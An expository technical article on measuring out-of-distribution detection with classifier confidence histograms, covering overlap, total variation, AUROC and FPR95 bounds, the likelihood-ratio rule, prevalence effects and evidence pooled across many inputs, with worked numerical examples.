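# Measuring out-of-distribution detection by comparing confidence histograms

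## Confidence scores, histograms and the terms of detection

Out-of-distribution detection means identifying inputs unlike the data a classifier was trained on. The simplest method uses the probability the classifier already assigns to its top answer. Researchers often judge this method by plotting histograms of that probability for familiar and unfamiliar inputs and looking at how far apart the two histograms are.

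A network trained on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, can only answer with a digit from 0 to 9. If it is given a picture of a shirt from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format, it will still output a digit. The user hopes that the digit's probability will be low enough for a program to refuse the answer or pass the picture to a person. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, uses this pair of datasets as a first example. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the everyday example of a food classifier, which should reject a selfie instead of labelling it as a dish.

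### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can be negative or greater than 1, so they are not probabilities. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results over all *K* classes.

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

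Suppose there are three classes, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the largest of these, 0.665.

Because the probabilities add up to 1, confidence cannot fall below 1/*K*. The minimum for the digit network is 0.1, and ideally a shirt would get a confidence near 0.1. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same confidence as 2, 1 and 0, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

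"Confidence" is only a name for this number, and a classifier with confidence 0.9 is not necessarily right nine times in ten. Some researchers plot other scores, which can change the side on which unfamiliar inputs should appear. Valdenegro-Toro's plot of digits and clothing shows entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. Unfamiliar inputs should therefore lie on the right of that plot, rather than on the left as they should in a plot of confidence.

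### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the classifier's training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source. For the digit network, a new MNIST digit is ID and the shirt is OOD. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier papers, so they wrote one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has almost none. Their example is pictures of cars given to an animal classifier.

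That definition concerns images together with their labels. Confidence reduces each image to a single number, so two groups with no images in common can still have the same confidence scores.

Data can differ from the training set through semantic shift, which introduces new classes, such as clothing when the model was trained on digits. It can also differ through covariate shift, which changes how the same classes look. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, where contrast and brightness change. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so a dataset can show either or both. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues based an experiment on the same idea, using a dataset that shows objects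 as photographs, sketches and other kinds of drawing. They divided its classes into two sets and counted only the photographs of one set as ID.

Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift alone makes an input OOD. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry dog as ID because a person would still call it a dog. *COOkeD* (2025) does the same, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle such images. Valdenegro-Toro counts dogs that look very different from the training dogs as OOD, including breeds missing from the training data. Flagging them is defensible, since a classifier may well do worse on a changed look even when every class is familiar. The choice affects a system's score, because flagging the blurry dog counts as an error for Zhang and colleagues but a success for Valdenegro-Toro. Most detection research concentrates on semantic shift, and "OOD" below means new classes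 unless otherwise stated.

OOD inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near OOD as new classes in a similar style, and far OOD as new classes in an obviously different style. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and cats, the near group includes CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other classes. The far group includes handwritten digits and textures.

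The labels "near OOD" and "far OOD" are loosely defined. The 2022 benchmark classifies Fashion-MNIST as near OOD for MNIST because the backgrounds look alike, while Valdenegro-Toro classifies it as far OOD in a table based on that same benchmark. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found sorting by content too ambiguous, so they sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Far OOD is therefore easier to detect on ImageNet partly because of how the datasets were sorted.

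### Building the two histograms

A researcher first trains the classifier on ID data, then collects ID images that the network did not train on. Training images would make detection look easier than it is, because the network was fitted to them. The researcher then chooses an OOD dataset and deletes any image that shows a known class. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. They train their classifier on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, use 9,000 others as the ID test set, and keep 1,000 more for tuning. The same network assigns one confidence to every test image, ID or OOD.

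The researcher then sorts the confidences of each group into the same bins and scales each histogram to a total area of 1. With *n* of *N* images in a bin of width *w*, the bar has height *n*/(*Nw*). If 1,800 of 9,000 ID images have confidence between 0.95 and 1.00, the bar is 1,800/(9,000 × 0.05) = 4 units high, and its area is 0.2, the share of ID images in that bin. Without this scaling, the bars for the more than 30,000 test images of Places365 would be much taller than those for 9,000 images from CIFAR-10, even if both groups had the same distribution of confidences.

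Scaling also hides how often OOD inputs occur, which a user would want to know. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested with one OOD example for every five ID examples. A deployed system might receive one in a thousand, but the scaled histograms would look the same at either ratio. Narrow bins with few images produce ragged bars, which tend to make the overlap look smaller than it is. The OOD histogram also describes only the chosen dataset, so replacing the clothing with photographs of street signs would change it without changing the ID histogram.

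*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made comparing confidence on held-out in-distribution data and on out-of-distribution data the standard baseline. Papers on later detection methods commonly report their results beside it.

### Three meanings of the gap

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. The method divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters each image before scoring it, which they say enlarges the "softmax score gap" between ID and OOD examples. This phrase could mean at least three things.

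The mean confidence gap is the average confidence on ID inputs minus the average on OOD inputs. Apart from these averages, the shapes of the histograms don't affect it.

The overlap is the area that the two scaled histograms share. The non-overlapping area is one minus the overlap, or the part of either histogram that the other does not cover. It is also known as the total variation distance, and it limits how well any detector based on confidence can do. Researchers who judge a plot by eye usually have this in mind. *Image Background Serves as Good Proxy for Out-of-distribution Data* (2023) compares confidence curves for ImageNet with curves for four OOD datasets and treats a bigger overlap as a sign of worse detection. Hsu and colleagues likewise treat a small overlap as a sign of a good score.

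The empty space is the range of confidence scores between the highest OOD score and the lowest ID score. It exists only when the histograms do not touch. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) argue in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that a gap of this kind matters in practice, because a system with a wide gap still works when its operator sets the threshold slightly wrong.

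Three invented pairs of histograms show how differently these quantities behave. "Even" means that the confidences are spread evenly over the range.

| Pair | ID confidence | OOD confidence | Mean gap | Non-overlapping area | Empty space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | even, 0.9 to 1.0 | even, 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Distant | even, 0.9 to 1.0 | even, 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.60 |
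| Mixed | 80% even over 0.9 to 1.0, 20% even over 0.5 to 0.9 | even, 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.675 | none |

The mixed pair has three times the mean gap of the touching pair, yet only the touching pair allows perfect detection.

### Cutoffs, AUROC and FPR95

A system that uses confidence to detect OOD inputs flags an input as OOD when the confidence is below a cutoff and accepts it otherwise. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that it flags.

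In the mixed pair, a cutoff of 0.6 catches half of the OOD inputs, since they are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.0. A quarter of the lower 20% of ID inputs also fall below 0.6, so the false alarm rate is 5%. Raising the cutoff to 0.96 increases the detection rate to 95%, but it also increases the false alarm rate to 68%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises every possible cutoff in one number. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the cutoff moves. AUROC equals the probability that a random ID input has higher confidence than a random OOD input, with ties counted as half, as *In or Out?* (2023) specifies. A score that carries no information gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

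For the mixed pair, an ID input with confidence *c* has higher confidence than a fraction (*c* − 0.2)/0.8 of the OOD inputs. The average ID confidence is 0.90, so the AUROC is (0.90 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.875.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when the cutoff is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both define it this way. Equivalently, it is one minus the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5%, so lower is better. In the mixed pair, the cutoff is 0.6 and the FPR95 is 50%.

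The name is ambiguous because it abbreviates "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" without specifying which class is positive. Liang and colleagues made ID the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich made OOD the positive class, so their version is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the mixed pair, the same histograms give 50% under the first definition and 68% under the second.

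Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, list papers that treat ID as the positive class and papers that treat OOD as positive, and point out that these papers cite one another without explaining the switch. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses another name, FNR@95, for the 2018 quantity. The OpenOOD benchmark changed its positive class from ID in 2022 to OOD in 2023. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD as positive but still measures FPR95 with 95% of ID data classified correctly. A reader comparing FPR95 figures from two papers therefore has to check both definitions first. AUROC doesn't have this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

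Here, OOD is the positive class, so "detection" always means catching an OOD input. FPR95 nevertheless keeps the meaning used for the 50% figure, the share of OOD inputs accepted when the system accepts 95% of ID inputs. This version is more practical because its cutoff depends only on ID data, which a developer already has. A cutoff that catches 95% of OOD inputs would require a sample of them in advance and would change with the OOD dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend tuning the cutoff on ID data or a separate validation set, then keeping it fixed across all the OOD test datasets, since a deployed system has to use one cutoff for all inputs.

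## Theory: how overlap limits the detection rate

A detector that uses only confidence must give the same answer for any two inputs with the same confidence. Where the ID and OOD histograms overlap, either answer will be wrong for some inputs. The area of the overlap determines the fewest mistakes the detector can make.

### The best accuracy from confidence alone

Suppose a detector receives equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, and its developer knows both histograms exactly. The table shows an invented pair of five-bin histograms. We call it the rising pair because the ID share divided by the OOD share rises with confidence.

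| Bin | ID share | OOD share | Smaller share | ID share ÷ OOD share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest confidence) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 5 (highest confidence) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | |

With 1,000 inputs of each kind, bin 2 receives 50 ID inputs and 200 OOD inputs. Flagging the whole bin causes 50 mistakes and accepting it causes 200, so the detector should flag it. In every bin, the better choice misclassifies only the smaller group. The mistakes add up to 20 + 50 + 100 + 200 + 200 = 570 out of 2,000 inputs, so the accuracy is 71.5%.

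The same argument works for any histograms. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the share of ID inputs in bin *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* the share of OOD inputs. The overlap is the smaller of *p<sub>i</sub>* and *q<sub>i</sub>*, summed over all bins. Since each kind makes up half of the inputs, the lowest possible error is half the overlap.

$$\text{best accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i) = 1 - \frac{\text{overlap}}{2} = \frac{1 + \text{TV}}{2}$$

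The total variation distance (TV) is one minus the overlap, or 0.43 for the rising pair. At a TV of 0 the detector can do no better than random guessing, and at a TV of 1 it can be perfect.

TV also limits how far the detection rate *D* can exceed the false alarm rate *A*. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, accuracy is the average of *D* and 1 − *A*, the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts.

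$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{D + (1 - A)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{D - A}{2}$$

Because accuracy cannot exceed (1 + TV)/2, *D* − *A* cannot exceed TV. For the rising pair, the best rule flags bins 1 to 3. It catches 60% of OOD inputs and flags 17% of ID inputs, a difference of 0.43.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, derive the same limit from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics. They show that the false alarm rate and the share of missed inputs add up to at least 1 − TV. Adding randomness to the detector doesn't help, because the limit is also TV for detectors that flag each input with some probability (*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, 2026).

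At a false alarm rate of 5%, a detector can therefore catch at most a fraction TV + 0.05 of OOD inputs, so FPR95 is at least the overlap minus 0.05. For the rising pair, this minimum is 0.52. The actual FPR95 is 0.68, because at that false alarm rate the detector can flag only the inputs in bin 1 and three-fifths of those in bin 2.

Strict targets require very little overlap. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) considers a plagiarism checker that should catch more than 90% of AI-written texts while accusing fewer than 1% of human writers. This requires a TV above 0.89, so the overlap must be below 0.11.

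### The likelihood-ratio rule

The likelihood ratio of a confidence score, shown in the last column of the table above, is its probability under the ID distribution divided by its probability under the OOD distribution. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the most accurate rule flags every input whose ratio is below 1. Many papers use the inverse ratio and flag high values, which gives the same rule.

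A user may care less about accuracy than about keeping false alarms under a limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published a result in 1933, now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that flagging the lowest likelihood ratios first gives the highest detection rate of any rule within that limit.

Flagging bin 1 of the rising pair catches 20% of OOD inputs and adds 2 percentage points to the false alarm rate. Flagging bin 5 catches the same 20% but adds 60 points. The detector should start with the bins that have the lowest ratios, because they catch the most OOD inputs per false alarm. If flagging a whole bin would exceed the false alarm limit, the detector flags just enough of that bin's inputs, chosen at random, to reach the limit.

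The proof is short. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that the likelihood-ratio rule flags an input in bin *i*, and let *b<sub>i</sub>* be the same probability for any rival rule. For some positive number *t*, the likelihood-ratio rule always flags bins where *q<sub>i</sub>* > *tp<sub>i</sub>* and never flags bins where *q<sub>i</sub>* < *tp<sub>i</sub>*. Every bin therefore satisfies

$$(a_i - b_i)(q_i - t\,p_i) \ge 0.$$

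Adding this up over all bins gives

$$D_a - D_b \ge t\,(A_a - A_b).$$

If the rival rule causes no more false alarms than the likelihood-ratio rule, the right-hand side is zero or positive, so the rival rule cannot have the higher detection rate.

The lemma applies to whole inputs as well as to scores. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) use it to identify the best possible OOD score. They note that the likelihood ratio is the right quantity whether a user limits one kind of error or weighs the two kinds against each other, and only the threshold changes.

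The ratio requires both distributions because using the ID distribution alone can be misleading. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, illustrate this with two bell curves centred on zero, a wide one for ID data and a very narrow one for OOD data. If the OOD curve is ten times narrower, its peak is ten times higher, so a value of exactly zero is ten times more probable under the OOD distribution, even though it is also the most typical ID value. A detector that flagged only values that are rare in the ID data would accept it.

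### Where a single cutoff falls short

For the rising pair, flagging the lowest ratios is the same as flagging the lowest confidences. The two rules can differ when some OOD inputs receive very high confidence. The next table shows an example, the two-ended pair, where OOD inputs are concentrated at both ends of the confidence range.

| Bin | ID share | OOD share | ID share ÷ OOD share | OOD minus ID, up to and including this bin |
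|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest confidence) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 7.00 | −0.10 |
| 5 (highest confidence) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The overlap is 0.60, so TV is 0.40 and the best accuracy is 70%. To reach 70%, the detector has to flag bins 1, 2 and 5. It then catches 85% of OOD inputs, with a false alarm rate of 45%. A single cutoff can't flag these three bins without also flagging bins 3 and 4, which lie between them.

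The last column gives the detection rate minus the false alarm rate for a cutoff just above each bin. The largest value, 0.30, is for the cutoff above bin 2, which gives an accuracy of 65%. The largest absolute difference between two such running totals is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. It cannot exceed TV, because TV is the largest difference over all possible sets of bins and a cutoff can select only some of those sets.

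A detector with a single cutoff can make errors even when the histograms do not overlap. Suppose that all ID inputs have confidence between 0.6 and 0.8, while half of the OOD inputs lie below 0.6 and half above 0.8. There is no overlap, so TV is 1 and a detector with two cutoffs classifies every input correctly. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only 0.5, which limits a single cutoff to 75% accuracy. The AUROC of confidence is also 0.5, the same as for a random score.

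Developers rarely know which OOD inputs will arrive, so a likelihood-ratio rule tuned to one OOD source can do worse than a plain cutoff on another. Suppose a developer tunes the rule to the two-ended pair, but the deployed system receives inputs from a different OOD source, with shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0, lowest confidence first. The tuned rule still flags bin 5, which now contains no OOD inputs, so every flag there is a false alarm. Its accuracy on the new source is 62.5%, compared with 77.5% for the plain cutoff above bin 2.

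| Rule | Accuracy on the two-ended pair | Accuracy on the new OOD source |
|---|---|---|
| Flag bins 1, 2 and 5 | 70% | 62.5% |
| Flag bins 1 and 2 | 65% | 77.5% |

Using a single cutoff on confidence assumes that unfamiliar inputs get lower confidence than familiar ones. When that assumption holds, computing the likelihood ratio would not improve detection.

### Bounds on AUROC

Overlap also limits AUROC. Since *D* − *A* cannot exceed TV and *D* cannot exceed 1, the curve of *D* against *A* can never rise above the lower of *A* + TV and 1. The area under that ceiling is

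$$\int_0^{1-\text{TV}} (A + \text{TV})\,dA + \int_{1-\text{TV}}^{1} 1\,dA = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

Sadasivan and colleagues proved this upper bound for detectors of AI-written text, but it holds for any score and any two distributions. It simplifies to 1 − overlap²/2, which is 0.838 for the rising pair.

The second form suggests when a score can reach the bound. Suppose that ID and OOD inputs share one range of confidence and are equally common at every point in it, with all other ID inputs above the range and all other OOD inputs below it. A random ID input and a random OOD input both fall in the shared range with probability overlap². When they do, the score ranks them correctly half the time. Otherwise, it always ranks them correctly. Sadasivan and colleagues construct a pair of distributions of this kind to show that nobody can improve the bound without further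 assumptions.

Most pairs of histograms fall short of the AUROC bound. Chakraborty and colleagues write that a likelihood-ratio detector attains the bound for any two distributions, but the rising pair is a counterexample. Its likelihood-ratio detector has an AUROC of 0.768, while the bound is 0.838. The detector reaches the ceiling *A* + TV at one threshold, where it flags bins 1 to 3, but its ROC curve lies below the ceiling at almost every other false alarm rate.

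The likelihood-ratio score also has a guaranteed minimum. As its threshold loosens, the detector flags bins with ever higher ratios, so each extra false alarm brings in fewer OOD inputs. The curve therefore gets steadily flatter and never dips below a straight line between two of its points. It starts at (0, 0), ends at (1, 1) and passes through a point that lies TV above the diagonal. The triangle with these three corners has an area of TV/2. Adding the area of 1/2 below the diagonal gives

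$$\text{AUROC of the likelihood-ratio score} \ge \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{TV}}{2}.$$

This minimum equals the best accuracy achievable with equal numbers of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. A score reaches it exactly when the likelihood ratio takes only two values, as it does for a detector that outputs only "flag" or "accept". Shapiro (1999), in *Bounds on the area under the ROC curve*, had already derived upper and lower bounds for general tests between two hypotheses.

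The table compares the bounds for three pairs, including the mixed pair from the previous section.

| Pair | Overlap | Lower bound, likelihood-ratio score | AUROC, likelihood-ratio score | Upper bound, any score | AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.57 | 0.715 | 0.768 | 0.838 | 0.768 |
| Two-ended | 0.60 | 0.700 | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.586 |
| Mixed | 0.325 | 0.838 | 0.875 | 0.947 | 0.875 |

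For the two-ended pair, confidence has an AUROC of 0.586. This can be below the minimum of 0.700 because that minimum applies only to the likelihood-ratio score. A low AUROC can therefore mean that the histograms overlap heavily, or that they differ in a way that ranking by confidence misses.

For a given overlap, the upper and lower bounds on the best possible AUROC differ by at most 0.125, so the overlap gives a fair estimate of that AUROC. Estimating the overlap from the AUROC is less precise. If the likelihood-ratio score has an AUROC of 0.90, the overlap can be anywhere from 0.20 to about 0.45, and the best accuracy on equal numbers of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is between about 78% and 90%.

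### When OOD inputs are rare

So far, half of the inputs have been OOD. Let π be the actual share of OOD inputs, or their prevalence. A bin then contains a share (1 − π)*p<sub>i</sub>* of all inputs that are ID and a share π*q<sub>i</sub>* that are OOD. The most accurate rule flags the bin when the OOD part is larger, which happens when

$$\frac{p_i}{q_i} < \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}.$$

At 50% prevalence the threshold is 1, as before. At 1% prevalence it is 1/99, or about 0.01. The lowest likelihood ratio in the rising pair is 0.10, which is above this threshold, so the most accurate rule never flags anything. It is right 99% of the time but detects no OOD inputs.

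| OOD prevalence | Bins that the most accurate rule flags | Its accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1, 2 and 3 | 71.5% | 50% |
| 30% | 1 and 2 | 77.1% | 70% |
| 10% | 1 | 90.2% | 90% |
| 1% | none | 99.0% | 99% |

For the rising pair, flagging stops being worthwhile once fewer than one input in eleven is OOD. If only 1% of inputs were OOD, a developer who kept the rule meant for equal numbers of OOD and in-distribution inputs would still catch 60% of the OOD inputs, but accuracy would fall to 82.8%, mostly because of false alarms.

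Zhang and Wischik express the role of prevalence as the probability that an input is OOD once its score is known. With the ID distribution on top of the likelihood ratio *L*, their formula becomes

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid \text{score}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1 - \pi)L}.$$

For bin 1 of the rising pair, *L* is 0.10. An input in this bin has a 91% probability of being OOD when half of all inputs are OOD, but only a 9% probability when 1% are. The score provides equally strong evidence in both cases, but the probability before seeing the score is much lower when OOD inputs are rare.

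These results depend on counting every mistake equally. A missed OOD input may be much more harmful than a false alarm, for instance when a vehicle's camera records an object its classifier was never trained on. If a miss counts *c* times as much as a false alarm, the threshold becomes *c*π/(1 − π). At 1% prevalence, a detector for the rising pair should start flagging bin 1 once a miss counts about ten times as much, and bins 1 to 3 once it counts about fifty times as much.

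The overlap, AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on the prevalence of out-of-distribution inputs, so a user cannot tell from them whether flagging is worthwhile in a particular system.

### Detectors that use more than the confidence

An overlap of 0.57 limits every detector that uses only confidence. Recalibrating the scores or training a second network on them cannot reduce the overlap, because no calculation on a piece of data can increase the TV between its two possible sources (the data-processing inequality).

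For TV, the inequality follows from the definition. Any event about the score, such as "the confidence is below 0.6", is also an event about the input, namely "the classifier gives this image a confidence below 0.6". The events about inputs therefore include every event about scores, along with many others, so the largest difference in probability over events about inputs must be at least as big as the largest over events about scores.

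Drawing a histogram is also a calculation of this kind. Merging bins 4 and 5 of the two-ended pair gives a bin with an ID share of 0.65 and an OOD share of 0.45. TV drops from 0.40 to 0.30 because the merged bin hides the excess of OOD inputs at the top. Wide bins can therefore make the overlap look larger than it is.

The inequality does not limit detectors that use the input itself. A digit and a shirt may both get a confidence of 0.6, so confidence cannot separate them, although a detector could easily do so from their pixels. Large overlap therefore shows that confidence is a poor score for separating the two groups, which may still be easy to tell apart by other means.

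The classifier's other outputs may also help. ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, divides the logits by a constant before computing confidence. The resulting confidence depends on all the logits, not just on the original confidence. For example, two inputs with class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, both have confidence 0.60. Dividing the logits by 2 changes their confidences to about 0.52 and 0.46, so a cutoff can separate them.

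*Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023) combines two scores computed from the features of a large pretrained network, one from a linear classifier and one from the distance to the nearest class average. The classifier score tended to work better when only the classes were new, and the distance score when the image style changed too. In theory, a pair of scores can never have a smaller TV than either score alone, because dropping one score is a calculation on the pair and no such calculation can increase TV.

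A method with a higher limit may not reach it. To compute the likelihood ratio, Vojíř and colleagues had to assume an OOD distribution, and they chose a very broad bell curve centred on low scores. If real OOD inputs are distributed differently, the Neyman–Pearson lemma no longer guarantees that their rule is the best one.

Other researchers use stand-in OOD data. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this to find unfamiliar objects within an image, and estimates the likelihood ratio directly instead of modelling each distribution. One way to estimate the ratio directly is to train a second classifier to tell ID examples from stand-in examples, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input an 80% probability of being OOD, the estimated ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation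 Estimation* (2026) instead trains a network to estimate a total variation distance and derives an OOD score from the estimate.

A TV of 1 between the ID and OOD inputs does not guarantee that a developer can find a good detector. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) examines when an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from examples. If the ID and OOD distributions can produce some of the same inputs, detection without any error is impossible in general. The paper proves that detection is not always learnable even if the distributions never produce the same input. However, it gives a method for detecting far OOD inputs, which are at least a fixed distance from every ID input.

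Measuring the overlap of inputs is difficult too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard estimates depend on how much the researcher smooths the data, and that they get worse as the number of dimensions grows. The paper proves a limit on the overlap that is easier to compute and uses the gap between the two averages. Confidence has only one dimension, so its overlap is much easier to estimate than that of images with thousands of pixels.

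### Evidence from many inputs

A detector can also do better by judging several inputs together, provided they all come from the same source. For example, a camera moved to a new site might send only unfamiliar images, and its operator could examine twenty of them before deciding.

If the inputs are independent, the detector multiplies their likelihood ratios. For example, two inputs from the rising pair, one in bin 2 and one in bin 5, have ratios of 0.25 and 3, which multiply to 0.75. If an ID source and an OOD source were equally likely beforehand, the detector should flag the two inputs. Summed over all 25 combinations of two bins, the overlap is 0.431, down from 0.57 for one input, and the best accuracy rises from 71.5% to 78.4%.

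The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, but the Bhattacharyya coefficient gives a simple upper limit on the overlap.

$$\rho = \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

The smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product, so the overlap is at most ρ. Kang and Hajek (2021) note in *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* that for *n* independent inputs, the probabilities and the coefficients both multiply. The overlap after *n* inputs is therefore at most ρ<sup>*n*</sup>.

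For the rising pair, ρ is 0.866. For one input, this is a loose upper limit on the overlap, which is actually 0.57. The limit falls to 0.24 after 10 inputs and to about 0.056 after 20, so a detector that uses all 20 can be right at least 97% of the time.

Kang and Hajek also give limits for unequal prevalence. The lowest possible error for a source is at most √(π(1 − π)) times ρ<sup>*n*</sup>. If 1% of sources are OOD, this limit is about 0.55% after 20 inputs from the rising pair. Never flagging would be wrong for 1% of sources, so flagging can now improve even simple accuracy.

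The number of inputs needed depends on how the two histograms differ. Because ρ² + TV² is never more than 1, the overlap after *n* inputs is at most e<sup>−*n*TV²/2</sup>. With a TV of 0.1, 600 inputs are always enough to bring the overlap below 0.05. Chakraborty and colleagues likewise find that the required number grows in proportion to 1/TV². Some pairs of histograms need far fewer inputs. If a tenth of OOD inputs have confidences that ID inputs never have, and the rest are distributed exactly like ID inputs, TV is again 0.1. But the overlap after *n* inputs is then 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 0.05 after 29 inputs.

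Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that reliable detection of AI-written text becomes impossible as its distribution approaches that of human writing. With a TV of 0.1, for example, no detector that judges one text at a time can have an AUROC above 0.595. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a social media account usually offers many posts, and that the TV between collections of human and AI posts approaches 1 as the collections grow. Sadasivan and colleagues objected that sentences in a document are often correlated, and that a teacher may not be able to ask a student for several essays. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* later pointed out that both sides had assumed a single, known distribution of human writing, but a teacher usually doesn't know how a particular student writes.

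The objection about correlation applies equally to images. Twenty consecutive frames from a fixed camera may be almost the same picture. If that picture falls in bin 3 of the rising pair, its likelihood ratio is 0.5, and 10% of ID images fall in the same bin. A detector that treated the frames as independent would multiply twenty ratios of 0.5 and get about one in a million. It would then report with near certainty that the camera was sending unfamiliar images, even though the twenty frames provide little more evidence than one.

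## Simulated scores: the mean gap, the overlap and AUROC compared

With simulated scores, a researcher can hold one measure of detection fixed while changing the others. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues did this with nine simulated detectors, each giving ID and OOD inputs scores between 0 and 1. They set the AUROC to 100% for three detectors, 95.49% for another three and 84.68% for the last three, and gave the detectors within each group very different histograms. The table also lists AUTC, the metric they proposed, and the mean gap, which can be calculated from AUTC with a formula derived below.

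| Detector | AUROC | AUTC (lower is better) | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.17% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 100% | 42.72% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 100% | 29.47% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 95.49% | 43.24% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 95.49% | 34.54% | 0.31 |
| 6 | 95.49% | 18.82% | 0.62 |
| 7 | 84.68% | 32.36% | 0.35 |
| 8 | 84.68% | 31.94% | 0.36 |
| 9 | 84.68% | 40.95% | 0.18 |

Choosing between Detectors 2 and 7 by mean gap would select the worse one. Detector 2 separates the two groups perfectly with a mean gap of about 0.15. Detector 7 has more than twice that gap, but it puts a random ID input and a random OOD input in the wrong order about 15% of the time.

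AUROC is more informative about the overlap than the mean gap is. It cannot exceed 1 − overlap²/2, so an AUROC of 95.49% means the overlap is at most 0.30. This bound holds for both detector 4 and detector 6, despite detector 4's mean gap of 0.14.

### AUTC and the mean gap

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues objected that AUROC does not reflect how hard it is to find a good cutoff, but they were not arguing for the mean gap itself.

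The touching and distant pairs from the first section both have an AUROC of 1, but the touching pair needs a more precise cutoff. In the touching pair, only a cutoff of 0.90 avoids all errors. A cutoff of 0.95 wrongly flags half of the ID inputs as OOD, and one of 0.85 misses half of the OOD inputs. In the distant pair, any cutoff from 0.30 to 0.90 avoids all errors.

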